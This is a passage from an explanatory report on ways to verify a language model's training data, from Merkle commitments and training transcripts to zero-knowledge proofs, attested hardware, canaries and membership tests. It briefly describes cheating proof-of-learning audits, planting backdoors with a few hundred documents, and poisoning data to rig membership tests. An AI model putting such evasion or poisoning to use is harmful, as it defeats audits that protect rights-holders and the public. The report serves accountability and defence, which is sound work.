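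Gatekeepers may also favour friendly researchers. A developer that chooses its own auditors can reject anyone likely to embarrass it, and researchers who hope to be invited back may soften their findings. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by having a regulator choose who gets access. The inspections at OpenAI show that a developer can give even its opponents access safely enough to satisfy a court. But only people who can pay for a lawsuit can get access this way, and non-disclosure agreements may keep the public from learning what they find.

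Confidential files can also leak, and a private source's name can't be made secret again once it is out. This is a good reason to let auditors inspect the data on site instead of sending them copies, and to give each recipient only what they need. A leaked Model Documentation Form would do much less harm than a leaked dataset, because it contains only descriptions. Developers already accept some risk of leaks from the employees and contractors who handle the data every day, and a few auditors at an isolated computer would probably add little to that risk.

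## Proving a disclosure is true without publishing the data

Suppose a developer states that it trained a model only on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. It is claiming both that it used the listed data and that it used no other data. Shen and colleagues call these claims precision and recall, respectively. If the developer had also trained on pirated books, its model would still pass every test on Wikipedia articles.

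Examples, such as a long passage that the model recites from a listed source, can support the claim that the developer trained on that source. The claim that the developer used nothing else is much harder to check, because an outsider doesn't know what unlisted data to test for. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, gives the example of a developer that trains on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. To rule this out, someone has to account for every step from the model's random starting weights to its finished ones.

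### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a dataset on one date and prove facts about it later. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. With a good hash function, finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many documents into a single hash, called the root. Suppose a dataset contains the Harbour Gazette's court report (A), a recipe (B), a football report (C) and a weather column (D). If H is the hash function and | joins two codes end to end, the developer calculates:

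1. a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D)
2. ab = H(a | b) and cd = H(c | d)
3. root = H(ab | cd)

The developer publishes only the root, in a dated public record. When the Gazette's editor asks for proof that the court report is in the dataset, the developer sends b and cd. The editor hashes their own copy of the report to get a, combines it with b to get ab, combines that with cd, and checks that the result matches the published root. The editor never sees the other three documents. These proofs stay short even for huge datasets, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. For Olmo 3's 3.15 billion distinct web documents, a proof would contain 32 hashes and take up about a kilobyte.

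A developer that sorts the documents by hash can also prove that one is absent, by showing that the hashes on either side of where its hash would be are neighbours in the tree. But this proof covers only one exact version of the document. A reprint of the court report with one extra space has a different hash, so a developer could prove that the editor's version was absent and still have trained on the reprint. Shen and colleagues consider this dependence on exact matches a key drawback of cryptographic methods.

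A commitment also doesn't prove what the model was trained on, since a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. It is useful mainly because the developer can't quietly rewrite its records later, for example after the editor sues. Zingg and colleagues suggest also using a public source of random numbers to choose which committed documents to train on, and in what order. A dishonest developer might then have to plant more poisoned documents, which could make them easier to find. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer trained on the chosen documents.

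### Checking a training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers link a model to its data by giving an auditor a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

This work builds on an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning, in which a checker re-runs parts of the training to confirm that someone really trained a model. Researchers found several ways to cheat it. A cheater could start from supposedly random weights that were already close to the finished model, or invent data that pushed the weights in the direction they wanted. They could also join checkpoints from two different runs and hide what the second model had learned before the join.

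Choi and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number r to get a seed: H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₙ) | r). The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
3. The auditor takes a sample of the data, such as 1%, and measures how well successive checkpoints predict it. A model tends to predict a text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor can see whether the improvement comes at the right time.
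4. The auditor retrains the model over any suspicious stretches and compares the weights.

The first step makes it very hard to fabricate an innocent-looking dataset afterwards, because changing one character of one document would change the order of all the data. Excluding the retraining, the new checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run.

In experiments on a version of GPT-2, the third step could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch. It could not detect extra data, because the auditor had no way of knowing which texts to test. Retraining did reveal extra data, but only in the stretches that the auditor retrained. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor retrains five at random. The auditor has a 97% chance of retraining at least one stretch with secret data if the developer added it to half of them, but only a 0.5% chance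 if the developer added it to one. A large addition might cause a visible jump in the weights, but a modest one would not.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The gap is serious because Souly and colleagues, in their experiments, planted a backdoor with 250 documents. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the model generates that data during training. Zingg and colleagues consider proof-of-learning too fragile to rely on.

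The auditor also has to see the developer's secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to avoid this. The auditor holds only hashes of the data and weights, and the tests run on computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage.

### Replaying every step

Retraining a model on the same data normally produces slightly different weights, because computers round their results and different chips add the same numbers in different orders. An auditor therefore has to accept a near match.

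Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, fixed the order of every addition and the source of every random number, so that different kinds of chip give identical results. It then trained a language model and published all the pretraining data, along with a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the hash matches.

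If volunteers replay every training step, they establish both claims, because a single undisclosed document would change the weights. Until they finish, they have established the claims only for the steps they have checked. If they have checked a random half of the steps, a developer that cheated in one step has a 50% chance of not having been caught. A complete replay would show exactly which data produced the model, but people would still have to search that data for poison.

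This kind of training cost about five times as much as an efficient ordinary run. Partly for this reason, the model learned from only 400 billion tokens, about 7% of the number in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. A closed developer could in principle let an auditor replay the training, but the auditor would need a lot of computing power.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. To prove that it trained a model on certain data, a developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the intermediate results, and writes each training step as a set of equations. The checker then sends random challenges, and a developer that had altered any of the numbers would almost certainly fail them.

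Checking is fast because the checker doesn't repeat the calculation. Much of the work in training is adding up long lists of products. With a technique called sumcheck, the two sides can verify a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left to check.

If such a proof covered every step from a random start, it would establish both claims for anyone who checked it, without showing them the data. The obstacle is the computing time the developer would need. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that took less than a second per step, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes per step for the image model VGG-11. They consider it impractical to prove every step of training for a large language model with current techniques.

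Proving fine-tuning is more manageable. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the proving time at two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on more hardware, with a final proof that a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

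These proofs take the original model as given. For the chatbot trained on posts from an addiction forum, they could show that fine-tuning used only those posts, but not what the original model had learned in pretraining. Because the proofs also hide the data, the forum's users would learn nothing from them unless the developer revealed which documents it had committed to.

Other systems prove less to save time. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a dataset that an authority has approved, without proving each training step. This could reassure a hospital's patients that a model came from authorised records, but it is weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else. Liang and colleagues' method leaves out the training data and instead proves how well a model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. A novelist could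 use it to get a trustworthy loss figure for their book from a closed model, though the figure would still be hard to interpret.

### Training inside attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep out even the computer's owner. Zingg and colleagues explain how developers could train models this way. When the training program starts, the chip computes a hash of the program's code and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The program then records hashes of the data it uses and the weights it produces. Anyone who has the code, data and weights can compare them with the signed report.

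This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and can support both claims. But people then have to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that nobody can break into the sealed area. Zingg and colleagues argue that only open models would gain the full benefit, because the public can't compare a hash with data it has never seen. An auditor with access to a closed developer's data could still make the comparison.

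Shen and colleagues describe another use, in which the data stays locked until the hardware confirms which program will read it. The Gazette could then license its archive for one training run and refuse to release it to any other program.

| Method | What it can establish | Who can check | Extra cost to the developer | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | What the developer committed to, and when | Anyone with the root, a document and its proof | Very low | No obvious limit |
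| Training transcript | That the developer used most of the listed data and made no large additions | An auditor who sees the data and weights | Low, but the auditor pays for retraining | 1 billion parameters |
| Complete replay | Both claims | Anyone, if the data is public | About five times normal training | 1.61 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Both claims, for the steps it covers | Anyone | About a thousand times each step, for LoRA | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only |
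| Attested hardware | Both claims, if the hardware is secure | Anyone with the code, data and weights | Fairly low | Small models and fine-tuning |

None of the five comes close to proving what a leading model was trained on. A proof about one set of weights doesn't show that a company's chatbot uses those weights. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider might secretly run a smaller model than it advertises. Proofs that an answer came from a particular model have reached a larger scale. The vendor of one system, Attestable, reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

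### Testing a model from outside

Without the developer's help, outsiders have to rely on statistical tests of the model. These tests can disprove the claim that the disclosure is complete, by finding a source the developer left out, but they can't prove it.

Bouaziz and colleagues object that membership inference tests don't come with a guaranteed false-positive rate. A novelist would need otherwise identical models trained without the novel to measure how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer used the book. The novelist can't train those models, and running the test on books published later is a poor substitute because those books differ from the novel in other ways. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the developer used the book.

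Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. Suppose training on an article lowers the model's loss on it by a tenth of the standard deviation between articles. The Gazette's editor can learn almost nothing from one article. If the editor compares 2,000 published articles with 2,000 unpublished ones, the expected difference is about three times the standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. However, the two groups must be alike in other ways, and they may not be, because editors usually have a reason for not publishing an article.

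A canary avoids this problem. The editor makes up 1,000 nonsense phrases, chooses one at random to add to the Gazette's articles, and keeps the other 999 secret. For a model that never trained on the published phrase, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the published one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it. This gives the editor a valid false-positive rate without training any models.

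Bouaziz and colleagues' hidden prompts and responses have the same advantage. If a secret response consists of random tokens, a model that did not train on the planted text can match it only by luck. For a five-token response and a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance that all five tokens are among the model's 20 most likely predictions at their positions is (20/49,136)⁵, or about 1 in 90 quadrillion.

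A data watermark is a subtle pattern spread through a text, such as an unusual preference between synonyms, that a model trained on the text learns and repeats. AI companies can watermark their models' output to detect rivals that train on it.

Shen and colleagues call canaries and watermarks "indisputable" evidence of data use, but that word is too strong. A stranger could copy the Gazette's canary onto a website that the developer had permission to use. The test would then show that the model had learned the phrase, but not that the developer had taken it from the Gazette. Filters may also remove a nonsense phrase before training, and the editor can't add one to copies that developers have already collected.

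### Rigging a membership test

*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone could poison training data to make membership tests give the wrong answer. It allowed for broad definitions of membership that count a close paraphrase as a copy.

To frame a developer, the attacker alters a copy of the target text until it no longer meets the definition but still has the same effect on the test. A model trained on the altered text then appears to have trained on the original. To hide real use, the attacker replaces a copy with a version that still meets the definition but produces a low score. Replacing a single text was enough to do this.

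In experiments on fine-tuned models, poisoning pushed the accuracy of several tests well below chance, so reversing their answers would have made them more accurate. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to poisoning. Roughly speaking, a test that reacts strongly to copies will also react to some texts just outside the definition of a copy.

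The attacker in this study could see the training data and replace documents in it, which is far more control than someone posting on the web would have. The experiments also did not cover pretraining. Even so, the result weakens the case for using these tests as evidence in court. Mangaokar and colleagues give the example of a disgruntled author who plants text to support a baseless lawsuit, and a judge might have no way of knowing that the text was planted.

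### Privacy makes these tests weaker

A novelist testing whether a model was trained on their book and a hostile neighbour testing for the court report both depend on the model revealing something about its training data. A developer that prevents this protects the defendant but makes the novelist's test less useful.

Differential privacy shows the conflict exactly. If it limits the effect of one document to ε, then every test for that document must satisfy:

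true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

If ε is 0.1 and the novelist wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test has at most a 0.11% chance of detecting that the developer used the book.

The editor may still be able to detect the use of the whole archive, because a limit that is strict for one article is very weak for 40,000 together. A developer could therefore protect the defendant and still leave the editor able to use dataset inference, or a canary repeated in every article. In practice, differential privacy makes language models considerably less useful. Developers can also limit memorisation by removing duplicates, which can weaken the novelist's test too, but without a guaranteed limit.

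Commitments, transcripts and attested hardware avoid this conflict because they rely on records of the training rather than on what can be inferred from the model. However, they require the developer to cooperate.

### What a commitment reveals

A plain hash protects a document only if nobody can guess its contents. An attacker who knows everything in a customer record except a six-digit account number can hash all million possible versions within seconds and see which one matches the published hash. The developer can't limit the number of guesses, because the attacker makes them on their own computer.

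Publishing only the root of a Merkle tree hides the individual hashes, but each proof reveals some of them. In the example with four documents, the editor received b, the hash of the recipe. If B had been the customer record, the editor could have tested guesses about the account number. Choi and colleagues' seed also uses plain hashes, so an auditor who received only the list of hashes could test guesses in the same way.

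Developers can stop outsiders from confirming guesses about a hashed document by adding a salt, a long random number, to the document before hashing it. Each document gets its own secret salt, so someone who guesses the document correctly can't confirm the guess without also guessing the salt. To prove later that the document was in the dataset, the developer reveals the document and its salt together. In the terms that Liao and colleagues use, the commitment is "hiding" because it reveals nothing about the document, and "binding" because the developer can't later substitute another document.

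Salts also prevent the novelist from checking a public list of hashes without help from someone who knows the salts. The simple proof of absence no longer works either, because a document's place in the sorted list depends on its secret salt. An auditor with access to the documents and salts could recalculate the root to confirm that the developer handed over the dataset it committed to, then search the text for the novel. That search could also find altered copies, which would not match a hash of the original.
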